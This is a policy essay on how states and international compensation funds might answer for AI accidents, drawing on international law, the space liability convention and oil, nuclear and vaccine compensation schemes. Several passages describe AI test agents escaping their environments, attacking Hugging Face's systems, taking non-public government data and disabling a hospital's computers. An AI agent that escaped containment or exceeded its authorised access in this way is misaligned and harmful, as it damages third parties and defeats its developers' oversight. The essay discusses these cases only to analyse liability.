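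A state can still be bound by customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they consider them legally required. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice confirmed in an opinion on climate change that all states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The court said this duty requires a state to regulate private companies, and that a state that doesn't is responsible for its own failure. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that such opinions do not bind states, but it expects this one to carry particular weight because all fifteen judges supported it.

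The court was more cautious about who pays. It found that states had not accepted the "polluter pays" principle as a rule that applies directly between them, except where a treaty provides for it. It also declined to discuss compensation for harm from lawful acts. A victim state that relies on customary law therefore has to show that the home state acted unlawfully.

### The steps of a claim

Suppose an American developer's test agent escapes and disables the computers of the Kenyan hospital. If Kenya brought a claim against the United States, it would first have to identify conduct by the American state, because a private company's acts do not normally count as the state's. Without that limit, every government would be responsible for everything anyone did on its territory.

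International law sets a strict test for holding a state responsible for private conduct. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, a government does not become responsible for a developer's accidents by buying its models, subsidising its data centres or owning some of its shares.

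The legal position changes when a government runs the system itself. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department. If an agent in one of its tests had damaged a Kenyan hospital, the institute's conduct would have counted as the United Kingdom's. The same would apply to an army using a commercial model. A private developer's act could also count as the state's if the government directed the specific operation or later adopted the act as its own.

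A government could not avoid responsibility by showing that its AI agent had disobeyed. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, notes that a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. He argues that a state that uses AI in cyber operations should therefore be responsible for any harm it could reasonably have foreseen. The rule was written for human officials, and no court has yet applied it to an AI agent. But it would avoid some of the difficulty American private law has with cases like the bouncer who leaves his post.

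If the developer were private, Kenya would have to show that the United States had breached its own duty of due diligence. The Swiss government accepted this kind of responsibility after a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel polluted the Rhine in 1986. According to the International Law Commission, it acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry well enough to prevent the accident.

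Kenya would then need to prove causation, which the International Court of Justice describes as "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. Because the wrongful act here is the government's failure to supervise, Kenya would have to show both that the agent disabled the computers and that proper supervision would probably have prevented it.

The court's 2007 ruling on the Srebrenica massacre shows how demanding this can be. The court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to try to prevent the genocide, but ordered no compensation because nobody had shown that fulfilling that duty would have prevented the killings. The evidence might sometimes be better in an AI case. OpenAI's report of the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack would help a victim argue that a competent inspector could have stopped the test. But the developer and its government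 would hold most of the records, and a claimant might never see them.

A state that breaches an obligation doesn't always have to pay compensation. In 2010, the same court found that Uruguay had wrongly authorised pulp mills on a shared river without properly informing Argentina. But it found no breach of the duty to prevent pollution, so it held that declaring Uruguay had broken the rules was enough. A home state that failed to warn others about a dangerous model might also face only a declaration if the model caused no harm.

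If Kenya proved all this, the United States would owe full reparation. It would have to restore the hospital's systems where possible and pay for losses it could not undo. Under the climate opinion, compensation can cover losses to a state's nationals as well as to the state itself. Where the amount is uncertain, the court can in exceptional cases award a single overall sum. It did so in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm during a war, though Congo had asked for more than $11 billion.

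The claim against the United States would belong to Kenya, not the hospital, which would have to rely on its government to bring the case and pass on the money. Kenya would also need somewhere to bring the claim. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority, and neither the United States nor China has done so for disputes in general. Unless a treaty gave the court jurisdiction, Kenya would have to negotiate or persuade the United States to agree, as Canada did, to arbitration.

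### Whether the rule covers AI

The 2001 articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission added this condition mainly to exclude the effects of monetary, social and economic policies, such as a rise in interest rates that hurts a neighbour's economy. According to the Commission's commentary, the activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality.

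On a narrow reading, the articles exclude nearly all AI accidents. Fumes injure crops through their chemical makeup, whereas an agent's instructions do harm through the information they contain. A data centre's heat and water use would count, but these are not what people usually fear from AI. On a broader reading, the activity need only lead to physical harm. The articles would then cover an agent that shut down a power station and left patients without ventilators, and perhaps one that wrecked a factory's machines.

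The broader reading seems better for such cases, because a blackout does the same damage whether a flood or software causes it. Many governments already take this approach to deliberate attacks. Marques points out that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge whether a cyber operation amounts to a use of force mainly by its consequences, such as deaths or severe disruption of critical infrastructure. But the rule on the use of force is separate and does not settle what the Commission meant.

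Even the broader reading would leave large gaps. The articles define harm as harm to people, property or the environment. Deleted medical records might count as damaged property if a court accepted that data can be property. That argument is harder to make for stolen data, since the owner still has the original. If a trading model cut the value of foreign pension funds by $10 billion without causing physical damage, the loss would look much more like the economic effects that the Commission wanted to leave out.

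The general duty that the International Court of Justice applied to Albania isn't limited to pollution, so a victim state could rely on it instead. States disagree about how far that duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands consider it binding, and the African Union, to which Kenya belongs, took a similar position in 2024. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough evidence in state practice to support a general obligation of due diligence. The United Kingdom likewise doubted that a specific rule for cyberspace had developed. UN members have agreed that states should not knowingly allow harmful cyber activity from their territory, but only as a voluntary norm.

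The word "knowingly" may matter more than the disagreement about whether the duty is binding. Many lawyers who accept the duty in cyberspace think it requires a government to stop operations it knows about, but not to monitor networks for new ones. That duty would be of little use in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, which was over before even the developer, OpenAI, realised that its agents were responsible. The environmental duty would be much more useful, because it requires a government to have laws and inspectors in place before anything goes wrong.

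California alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites, but Australia would struggle to bring a claim against the United States. OpenAI is a private company, so its conduct would not count as that of the United States. The alleged harm was to data, which makes a claim under the 2001 articles doubtful. Australia's published view is that a state should take reasonable steps to end a wrongful cyber operation if it knows about the operation and can stop it. Unless American officials knew what the models were doing, even that view would give Australia little to claim for. Australia would have to argue that the United States should have supervised the testing from the start.

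The most persuasive argument for extending the environmental rule to AI is that the International Court of Justice based the duty to prevent environmental harm on a more general principle, that a state may not use its territory in ways that seriously harm others. That principle is not limited to pollution. But customary law comes from what states do and accept, and so far the main home state of frontier developers has declined to accept such a duty for AI.

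### What reasonable supervision might require

Nobody has written an agreed international standard for supervising a frontier developer. The 2001 articles and the climate opinion suggest what one could contain:

- **Authorisation.** Developers would need the government's permission before training or testing systems that could seriously harm other countries, and again before a major change in what those systems can do.
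- **Assessment.** The government would have someone competent examine the risk to people abroad before giving permission.
- **Inspection and enforcement.** Officials would check that test environments were properly isolated, investigate incidents and have the power to stop a project.
- **Warning.** The government would tell countries that were likely to be affected about serious risks, and alert them quickly after an accident.

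How much care a state must take depends on the danger and on the state's resources. The International Law Commission expects much stricter rules for activities that could cause a disaster, and it expects more from a rich country with experienced regulators than from a poor one. This partly answers the objection from Bhopal. A small country that hosts a foreign developer's data centre would have to be vigilant, but nobody could reasonably expect it to evaluate frontier models as thoroughly as the United States does.

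A government also has to act on risks it ought to know about. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice agreed with an earlier ruling that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the science is uncertain. Before 2026, a government might have argued that an escape from a test environment was speculative, but it could hardly do so after the Hugging Face attack and the incidents Anthropic disclosed.

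Weak national law should not excuse a state. During the American Civil War, private British shipbuilders built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, which attacked Union shipping. Britain later told an arbitration tribunal that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a state's duty to amend inadequate laws, and in 1872 it awarded the United States $15.5 million. By the same reasoning, a home state could not defend itself by showing that it had no law against an unsafe test.

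The climate opinion describes due diligence as including legislation, monitoring and enforcement, so the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets no penalties, would give the United States only a partial defence. A government could reply that the court called for an especially strict standard because the evidence of danger from greenhouse gases is indisputable, whereas experts still disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. That is a fair reply to a demand that it halt development, but a less convincing reason not to inspect test environments that agents have already escaped from.

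Warning other countries would be harder. A useful warning about what a model can do might also reveal to a rival how far ahead the developer is or how to attack a hospital. Under the 2001 articles, a state may withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, and a government could class most of the important facts about a frontier model as one or the other. The articles also don't give other countries a veto over the project.

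### A satellite and a reactor

Space is the main exception to the rule that a victim state has to prove carelessness. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is strictly liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if a private company built and launched the object. The states that launched the object, paid for the launch or provided the site all count as launching states, and each can owe the full amount. If one space object damages another in space, the state responsible for the first object pays only if it was at fault.

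The only well-known claim under the convention followed the crash of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. It broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across a vast area. Nobody was hurt. Canada spent about C$14 million finding and removing the debris but claimed only C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs such as the salaries of staff it would have had to pay anyway. In 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and a little over a fifth of what Canada had spent.

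Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, which would have been nearly impossible for a secret military satellite. A state harmed by AI would have just as little access to a foreign developer's records. Canada's loss, like Hugging Face's, was almost entirely the cost of cleaning up. But the settlement did not decide whether such costs counted as damage under the convention, and the Soviet Union did not admit liability.

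The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in 1986 was far worse, yet no state brought a claim against the Soviet Union. Radioactive material spread across Europe, and workers at a Swedish power station detected it before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Several governments destroyed food or compensated their farmers. Britain did not lift its last restrictions on sheep until 2012.

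The Soviet state ran the reactor, so private ownership was not an obstacle to a claim. There was also good reason to think that the state had been careless in designing the reactor and in delaying its warning to other countries. But the Soviet Union had not joined either of the international treaties on nuclear liability, and it did not accept the general authority of the International Court of Justice. A claim would have rested on customary law, which was less settled than it is now. Other countries with reactors also had reason to fear a precedent that someone might use against them. They chose to prepare for the next accident, and within months they had agreed treaties on early warning and emergency help.

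The treaty may not be the only reason the two cases ended differently. Canada was a single claimant with a small claim, while claims after Chernobyl could have come from much of Europe and run to enormous sums. The Soviet Union might have refused to pay those under any rule. Still, the Canadian case suggests that a victim state has a better chance of being paid when the home state has agreed beforehand that it will owe something, whether or not it was careless.

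### Whether the space rule should cover AI

Under strict liability, victim states would not have to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory. The home state, like a strictly liable developer, would also have a reason to consider the danger that remains after reasonable precautions. Under a duty of due diligence, the victims bear any harm that results from that remaining danger.

A state can shift the cost from taxpayers to developers by requiring insurance. The United States requires private launch companies to insure against claims from the public, up to $500 million, partly because it may have to pay for their accidents under the convention. It could require the same of AI developers. Without such a requirement, strict state liability could do more harm than good, because developers would have even less to fear from an accident if they knew their government would pay foreign victims.

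Identifying the responsible state is much harder for a model than for a satellite. A state has to approve a satellite's launch, and the satellite stays the same object afterwards, but an openly released model may be altered. If the Southeast Asian medical chatbot in the earlier example harmed patients in a third country, its maker's home state and the United States could each blame the other. The United States might have to answer for every altered copy forever, or it might ban open release to avoid doing so. A narrower rule could make the developer's home state liable only for systems that the developer still controlled. This would cover runaway test agents, whose source is clear once someone has traced them.

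AI accidents are also more frequent than satellite accidents. Satellites rarely hurt anyone on the ground, so states could accept strict liability without expecting to pay much. AI systems make mistakes every day, and a government could not sensibly settle a claim for each one, so an AI treaty would need a threshold like the one in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. It would also have to say whether it covered lost data and money, since the space convention covers only death, injury, damage to health, and lost or damaged property.

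The strongest evidence against extending the rule is that states have rarely wanted to. By 2006, they had decades of experience with schemes for oil spills, nuclear accidents and other hazards, yet the International Law Commission found that they had accepted state liability "essentially" only for outer space. Elsewhere they preferred to make the operator pay first. But some losses are larger than the operator and its insurer can cover, and strict state liability would be most useful if it began at that point. The developer would still pay small claims, and its home state, which had allowed it to take the risk, would owe the rest of the larger ones.

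## The case for a common compensation fund

A home state can cover losses that a developer and its insurer cannot, but only after someone identifies that state and persuades it to pay. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, it could not name the firm responsible, let alone a government. A common compensation fund, financed by companies or governments in many countries, would pay victims first and could seek reimbursement later. Under this no-fault scheme, claimants would have to show what they lost and that a danger the fund covers caused the loss, but not that a particular firm or state had been careless.

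Tran thinks this approach suits AI because carelessness is hard to prove when nobody can fully inspect the system and firms in several countries helped to build it. A single scheme would also give victims in countries with weak courts or few insurers somewhere to claim compensation. Tran compares similar schemes for other dangers but does not propose a particular institution for AI. Tran also questions whether such a fund would have enough money and whether the public should supply it.

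### Oil spills

In February 2024, a barge called the *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil, some of which reached the Dutch island of Bonaire. The barge had no insurer, and investigators could not establish who really owned it or which country had registered it. The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds, which governments manage and the oil industry pays for, had still paid victims about TT$44 million (roughly $6.5 million) by the end of 2025, according to the Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

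Usually the tanker's registered owner pays first. The owner is liable even if the crew did nothing wrong, but only up to a limit that depends on the ship's tonnage (IOPC Funds, 2017). A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of heavy, slow-to-disperse oil must have insurance. The treaty channels claims to the owner, so victims cannot use it to sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer or the salvage team. The owner may then try to recover the money from others under national law (IOPC Funds, 2025). If the owner's money runs out, or nobody can find the owner, the fund pays. Some countries have joined an extra layer of compensation, which brings the total available for one spill to about $1 billion.

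The fund gets its money from the companies that receive the oil. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year pays a fixed amount per tonne. In November 2025, the IOPC Funds (2025) set the levy at about 0.55 pence per tonne for running costs and smaller claims, plus 0.42, 0.35 and 1.04 pence for three large spills. A refinery that received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years would owe about £236,000.

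The fund keeps a separate account for each large spill. Companies pay into it according to how much oil they received in the year before the spill, so they cannot reduce their bill by importing less afterwards. The fund also returns any money it does not need. Companies contributed £118 million after the tanker *Erika* sank off France in 1999, and eventually got £51.2 million back.

In an AI version, the developer or the firm running the system would pay first, as the shipowner does. Large business customers would pay into the fund, as oil receivers do. The fund could charge them per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers usually bill), with a threshold to exempt small businesses.

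The oil fund has three main conditions for covering a spill: it must have affected a member country, the cargo must have been the right kind of oil, and the vessel must count as a ship. An AI fund could similarly require that a loss occurred in a member country and that a covered type of AI system caused it. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, so it could have claimed immediately. Other victims would find it harder to tell whether AI caused their loss. Oil on a beach is obvious, but a stolen password looks much the same whether an AI agent or a human criminal used it. The fund would need its own investigators, and it would probably pay some victims of ordinary crime by mistake.

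The oil fund has also shown that it can handle many small claims. After the *Princess Empress* sank in the Philippines in 2023, nearly 37,000 claims, mostly from the fishing industry, led to payments. After another Philippine spill the following year, staff took mobile claims offices to the affected communities. A spill in Singapore brought claims from 137 fishers in Malaysia, who applied to the same office as the victims in Singapore. A flaw in a widely used AI model could similarly cause thousands of small losses in several countries.

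### Nuclear accidents

Many European countries have agreed to pay for nuclear accidents in layers. According to Tran, the reactor's operator must have at least €700 million of insurance, its country adds at least €500 million, and the member countries together add at least €300 million. More than half of this minimum total comes from taxpayers, whereas under the American Price-Anderson Act the owners of other reactors would pay most of the bill.

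The *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, which came into force in 2015, is open to countries around the world. The country where the reactor stands must ensure that at least 300 million SDR is available. (The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, and 300 million was worth about £307 million in December 2025.) If this is not enough, all member countries contribute to a joint fund. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, only the operator is liable, whether or not it was at fault, and the courts of one country hear all the claims.

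The joint fund pays only for damage in member countries, and it normally reserves half its money for victims outside the country where the accident happened. Suppose an accident causes $9 billion of damage at home and $1 billion abroad, and the fund has $1 billion. If it shared the money in proportion to the damage, foreign victims would get $100 million. With half reserved for them, they get at least $500 million.

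Two parts of this convention would be useful for AI. It treats a "series of occurrences having the same origin" as one incident, so a single claims process could cover a faulty model that disabled hospitals in a dozen countries. It also covers the cost of preventing damage when the threat is grave and imminent. An AI fund could therefore pay a hospital that shut down its computers because a runaway agent had entered a supplier's network, even if the agent never reached the hospital.

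Tran expects arguments over what counts as an AI incident. The layered system for nuclear compensation partly avoids this problem, because its joint fund pays only after the national money has run out. If each country had to cover the first $1 billion of an AI accident, governments would need to agree only on how to treat the rare cases above that amount, not every chatbot's mistake.

A reactor has one operator, usually a large company, but an AI system's operator is much harder to identify. The Southeast Asian medical chatbot in the earlier example has an American developer that no longer controls the model and a local firm that might go bankrupt after a few claims. Trout would make the developer of a frontier model solely liable for catastrophes, which is simple but could be unfair if someone else had altered the model. Germany and Austria raised a related objection when countries were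 drafting the European nuclear rules, worrying that channelling would put more on operators than they could bear and let other careless parties escape liability. A fund would make a poor choice of operator less harmful to victims by covering what the chosen firm could not pay.

The nuclear rules also set deadlines for claims. The Paris Convention, the main European treaty, generally gives people ten years to claim for damaged property, and many countries now allow 30 years for injuries. Tran thinks pooled funds might help with gradual AI harms that nobody can trace to one firm, such as the erosion of reliable information. The nuclear and oil schemes are weak precedents for this, because they pay for losses caused by an identifiable accident.

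### Vaccine injuries

During the Covid pandemic, vaccine manufacturers required governments to cover the cost of lawsuits over side effects. Many poorer countries could not afford that risk. COVAX, the international programme that supplied them with vaccines, set up a no-fault compensation scheme for 92 low- and middle-income countries and territories. According to WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program*, it was the first international scheme of its kind.

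A person could claim after a serious reaction that caused permanent impairment, and a family could claim after a death. Applying was free, and a panel of nurses assessed the medical evidence. The main payment was:

national income per person × 12 × harm factor

The harm factor ran from 0.1 to 1.5, depending on the injury. The scheme also paid $100 a day for up to 60 days in hospital. According to FDAnews' *WHO Compensation Program for COVID-19 Vaccine Side Effects Launched*, someone in Malawi, where income per person was $411.55, could receive at most $7,407.90 under the main formula.

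Donors paid for the scheme through a levy on each dose, WHO says. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX plans per dose vaccine levy to fund compensation scheme* reported a planned rate of 10 cents. COVAX hoped to deliver up to 1.7 billion doses to these countries in 2021, so the levy would have raised up to $170 million. The scheme also had $150 million of insurance, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *150 million made available for COVID 19 vaccine adverse event compensation scheme*.

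The nearest AI equivalent would be a small fee that the developer or an aid donor could pay for each user of a medical chatbot in a poorer country. A death or permanent injury would trigger a payment. No company would have to accept liability before the victim received the money, so there would be no need to determine who the operator was.

A medical panel would still have to decide whether the chatbot had caused the harm. Clinical trials give doctors some idea of the side effects to expect from a vaccine. But if a patient follows a chatbot's bad advice and gets worse, the panel has to judge what would have happened with good advice. It might also need records of the conversation, which the company would hold.

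National vaccine schemes show how difficult such claims can be. By June 2024, one American scheme had decided 3,483 claims and found only 92 eligible for compensation, about 3%, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditor. Some of the rejected claims may have been weak, so the figure alone doesn't show that the scheme was unfair. Britain's scheme pays £120,000, but only to people with at least 60% disablement. In *No-Fault Compensation Schemes for COVID-19 Vaccines*, Fairgrieve, Rizzi and colleagues (2023) call that threshold arbitrary and the payment far too small for serious injuries. They found that Nordic schemes pay quickly and openly, but that many others publish too little information to be judged.

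COVAX also reduced manufacturers' risk of being sued. That was easier to justify for vaccines than it would be for AI, because vaccinated people helped to protect others. Tran points out that most AI developers are private companies with commercial aims, and that their products don't clearly benefit the public in the same way.

### How to divide the bill

The oil fund bases its charges on oil received, the nuclear fund bases them mainly on reactor capacity, and COVAX charged for doses. An AI fund could divide its costs in at least five ways, and each would give countries and companies different incentives.

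The fund could charge states according to where AI developers are located. A developer's home state can inspect it and stop a dangerous test, so it makes sense to charge that state. But a few governments would then pay nearly everything, and they would have little reason to join. This would also be close to strict state liability, which states have rarely accepted.

Contributions to the fund could be based on revenue, which companies already report, and those that earn the most from AI would pay the most. But a charge on revenue would not have added to the cost of the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and companies might move their reported sales to countries outside the scheme.

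The fund could set each country's contribution by its **computing capacity**. This would reflect internal tests as well as products. It is also the closest match to the nuclear formula, which counts the thermal power of each country's reactors. But computers that forecast the weather would count as much as those running dangerous experiments, unless the fund excluded them. A country that hosted a foreign developer's data centre could also have to pay for tests it had no power to supervise. The fund could avoid this by counting the capacity each country's companies control, wherever the machines are.

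If contributions were based on use, the people who benefit from AI would pay for its accidents, as oil receivers do for spills. But the countries that relied most on a faulty model would be the most likely to be harmed and would also pay the most. A developer's home state could pay very little if most of the developer's customers were abroad.

Countries could contribute to the fund according to their national wealth. Rich countries can afford to pay more, and they can't easily hide the size of their economies. But a country's contribution would not depend on how careful its AI developers were, or on whether it had any.

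Suppose countries A, B and C must share the $10 billion cost of an accident. A has 70% of the world's computing capacity and 25% of its income. B has 20% of each. C, which could stand for a large group of countries acting together, has 10% of the capacity and 55% of the income. The figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

| How the fund divides the bill | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 7.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
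| National income | 2.50 | 2.00 | 5.50 |
| 90% capacity, 10% income | 6.55 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| Nuclear formula, before its cap | 6.59 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

In the 90/10 mix, the fund splits $9 billion according to capacity and $1 billion according to income. A pays 70% of the $9 billion plus 25% of the $1 billion, or $6.55 billion. C pays $4.05 billion less than it would if shares depended on income alone.

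The nuclear formula, which the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)* sets out, is slightly different. Each country owes 300 SDR for each megawatt of its reactors' thermal power. The convention then adds another 10% and divides it according to the rates at which countries contribute to the United Nations, which depend mainly on national income. A country's contribution is:

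300c + 0.1 × 300C × (u/U)

Here c is the country's reactor capacity and C is the total for all members, while u is the country's UN rate and U is the total of the members' rates. Since the 10% is added to the capacity-based amount, capacity determines 10/11 of the total, or about 90.9%, and UN rates determine the other 9.1%. The last row of the table applies these proportions to the invented shares, using income in place of UN rates.

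The convention's cap makes a much larger difference. It limits a country's share of the total to its UN rate plus 8 percentage points, unless the accident began there. For A, the limit is 33%, so if the accident began in B or C, A would pay $3.3 billion instead of $6.59 billion. The formula does not make B and C cover the difference, so the fund would have $3.29 billion less for victims.

The IAEA explains that the cap was meant to protect countries with many reactors while membership was small. It loosens as the members' total capacity grows. The oil fund's extra layer once had a similar cap, but companies in other countries paid the shortfall. When that layer collected its first contributions in 2006, Japan received almost 32% of the relevant oil, but the rules limited its share of contributions to 20%. The limit lapsed in 2010, when the total amount of oil had grown enough. An AI fund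 that needed a country like A as an early member might have to offer a similar cap, and it would have to choose whether victims or other members bore the cost.

The nuclear formula would also raise far less than $10 billion. It sets a fixed amount per megawatt, so the joint fund doesn't grow with the damage. If the members had 625,000 megawatts of thermal capacity, the point at which the cap begins to loosen, the joint fund would be about 206 million SDR (roughly £211 million), or about 3% of the cost of the accident. Even the oil scheme's $1 billion would cover only a tenth of it. An AI fund could promise more and collect it over many years, but governments or lenders would have to advance the money to the victims.

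### Whether a fund would make accidents more likely

Tran warns that a state-backed fund, like underpriced government insurance, could subsidise developers. Countries might also compete for developers by offering weak safety rules, knowing that other members would share the cost of any accidents.

How serious this problem is depends on who pays. In the oil scheme, companies pay the contributions directly, and a government pays into the main fund only if it has volunteered to. The joint nuclear fund takes public money, although a government can recover it from the industry. In the United States, *42 USC 17373* provides for allocating the cost of American contributions. Tran sees a better case for public money where governments are closely involved in the risk, for instance because they run the AI system or partner with the developer.

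The way a fund divides its bill also affects how carefully governments supervise developers. In the ten-billion-dollar example, $30 million of testing would remove a 1% chance of the accident. Suppose the developer is in A and the fund compensates every victim in full. What A pays then depends on its share of the bill, not on where the damage occurs. If the fund charges by capacity, A's expected cost is $70 million, so its government has a good reason to order the testing. If the fund charges by income, A's expected cost is only $25 million, which is less than the testing costs, so its government has no selfish reason to order it.

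Charging by capacity would fail if the developer were in C. C would expect to pay only $10 million, so it would also allow the release without testing. A national layer like the nuclear convention's could fix this. If the home state had to pay the first $3 billion before the fund divided the remaining $7 billion by capacity, C would pay $3.7 billion after an accident. Its expected cost would then be $37 million, which would give it a reason to order the testing. The other members would still share most of the bill.

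Each developer needs its own reason to be careful. The oil levy is a poor model for this, since a refinery pays the same per tonne whether the tankers that supply it are new or barely seaworthy. Suppose two AI developers have the same computing capacity, but one has a 3% chance of causing a $1 billion loss and the other a 1% chance. To cover their expected losses, they need to contribute $40 million between them. A flat levy on computing capacity would charge each of them $20 million, while a risk-based levy would charge them $30 million and $10 million. If the riskier developer reduced its chance to 1%, it would save $20 million under the risk-based levy but only $10 million under the flat one, because its competitor would save the other $10 million.

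A risk-based levy would be as hard to set as Trout's government fee. An international fund would also face a political problem, since governments would have a reason to defend low risk estimates for their own developers. The fund might do better to base discounts on things inspectors can check, such as whether a developer isolates its test environments and reports incidents promptly.

The fund could also pay victims and then sue a reckless developer to recover the money. This process, called recourse, would answer part of Germany and Austria's objection, since careless parties would not escape paying just because the fund had compensated their victims. If recourse were limited to recklessness, the levy would cover ordinary accidents, and developers would know that paying it would not protect them if they ignored a serious danger.

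Recourse can be very slow. The tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, and oil companies contributed £119 million to the fund's account for the spill. In 2025, the fund was still pursuing a claim in France against the American Bureau of Shipping, an organisation that checks whether ships meet technical standards. The bureau claimed sovereign immunity, a protection that normally belongs to states, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*. In the *Gulfstream* case, the fund has not been able to identify the vessel's true owner. A known AI developer would be easier to find, but if it already expected an accident to bankrupt it, the threat of recourse would give it little extra reason to be careful.

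The oil industry has a quicker way to shift some of the cost back to shipowners. The owner of the *Terranova*, a small tanker that sank in the Philippines in 2024, is legally liable for up to 4.51 million SDR. Under a voluntary agreement among owners of small tankers, the owner and its insurer will reimburse the fund for payments up to 20 million SDR. AI developers could make a similar promise when they join a scheme, so that the fund could recover part of its money without proving fault.

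Any of these arrangements would be weaker if developers could avoid insurance. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* reported in November 2025 that governments were worried about a growing fleet of tankers carrying Russian oil. If such a ship caused a spill and its owner or insurer could not pay, the IOPC Funds might have to pay more. A fund for AI would face the same problem with developers that had no insurance or were based outside the member countries. It could charge uninsured developers more, but only if its members could find them and make them pay.

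Another objection is that poor countries would pay for risks that rich countries take. Under the income rule in the table, C pays more than half the bill though it has only a tenth of the computing capacity. The 90/10 mix greatly reduces this problem. A country with 0.01% of world income and no large data centres would owe $1 million under the income rule but $100,000 under the mix. The nuclear convention goes further and exempts countries that have no reactors and pay the minimum UN rate. An AI fund could copy this exemption at little cost to its other members.

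The fund would also have to pay victims in poor countries fairly. Under the COVAX formula, someone in a country with ten times Malawi's income per person could receive ten times as much for the same injury. Linking payments to local incomes makes sense for lost wages, but it is much harder to defend for a death or a permanent disability. The fund could instead pay everyone the same minimum for the injury itself and add a separate amount for lost income.

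## Whether liability would slow development too little or too much

A levy, premium or court judgment can reduce accidents only if developers change their plans because they expect to pay it. Some critics of liability think damages come too late for the worst accidents, so governments need to control dangerous development directly. Others think liability would hold back useful products and leave the market to the few companies that can afford the lawyers.

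### Control before the accident

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law should have an important but secondary role. They expect it mainly to fill gaps until legislators create a proper regulator. A court cannot make a developer pay in full for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds its assets, and judges develop the law one case at a time, which may be too slow for AI. Liability also won't deter a developer that badly underestimates the danger.

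Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, is more critical. He defends negligence as the best foundation tort law has to offer, but calls tort liability inadequate and in some respects "actively perverse". Society depends heavily on developers to discover what their own models might do, but a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to test them too closely, because a result that reveals a danger could become a claimant's best evidence. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to investigate models and reduce their risks before anyone gets hurt.

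Some critics would limit the pace of development itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* says that slowing down is the sensible course, because today's systems can hack technology companies but are not yet willing or able to black out the north-eastern United States. A pause now would allow time for research and for new institutions. Liability only makes going ahead more expensive, and a rich or overconfident developer may do so anyway.

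Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replied that a regulator would have to solve the same problems with less information. To decide how much testing to require, a regulator must estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can study a system that has already failed. Regulators are good at making companies adopt precautions that experts already know. But nobody knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so Weil wants developers to have a financial reason to look for better methods. He would have legislators set the liability rules in advance. He would also require insurance, so that a cautious insurer could stop an overconfident developer.

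For harm too large to pay for, Weil again relies on extra damages, and he gives figures for his example of the deceptive clinical trial. Suppose 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, and releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe was $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million on top of compensation. The developer would pay too little under this calculation unless the smaller accident was certain to happen. The fuller formula in Weil's longer paper avoids this problem.

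Weil also rejects the nuclear insurance law that van der Merwe and colleagues suggest as a model. That law caps liability, leaving the public with any losses above the cap. He thinks a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, and that engineers at least know how to run reactors safely. For AI, he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the largest losses, since a developer has no financial reason to prevent losses that fall on someone else.

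The breaches of 2026 are evidence for both sides. They are the kind of smaller accident that Weil's extra damages depend on, but a regulator could have required well-isolated test environments and prompt reports without any new science.

Weil himself sees gaps that liability would leave. In *The Limits of Liability*, he notes that safety research benefits every company, so each has a reason to let others pay for it, and he suggests prizes and subsidies. He also describes a case in which one laboratory publishes details that help slower rivals catch up, the leader hurries to stay ahead, and the leader's system then hurts someone. The laboratory that published the details contributed to the danger, but nobody could sensibly hold it liable.

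### Products that might never reach the market

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that much of America's recent innovation happened where companies had little to fear from lawsuits. Software companies have faced little risk, he says, because they disclaim responsibility in their contracts, courts have struggled to define careful programming, and most tort claims concern physical harm. Ball warns that liability could bring the industry's growth to a "dramatic halt".

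He lists Covid vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches among the technologies that benefited from legal waivers. These examples are weaker than they look, because in both cases the government put something in the place of ordinary lawsuits. American launch companies have to insure against claims from the public, and people with vaccine injuries could apply to a compensation scheme, though few succeeded.

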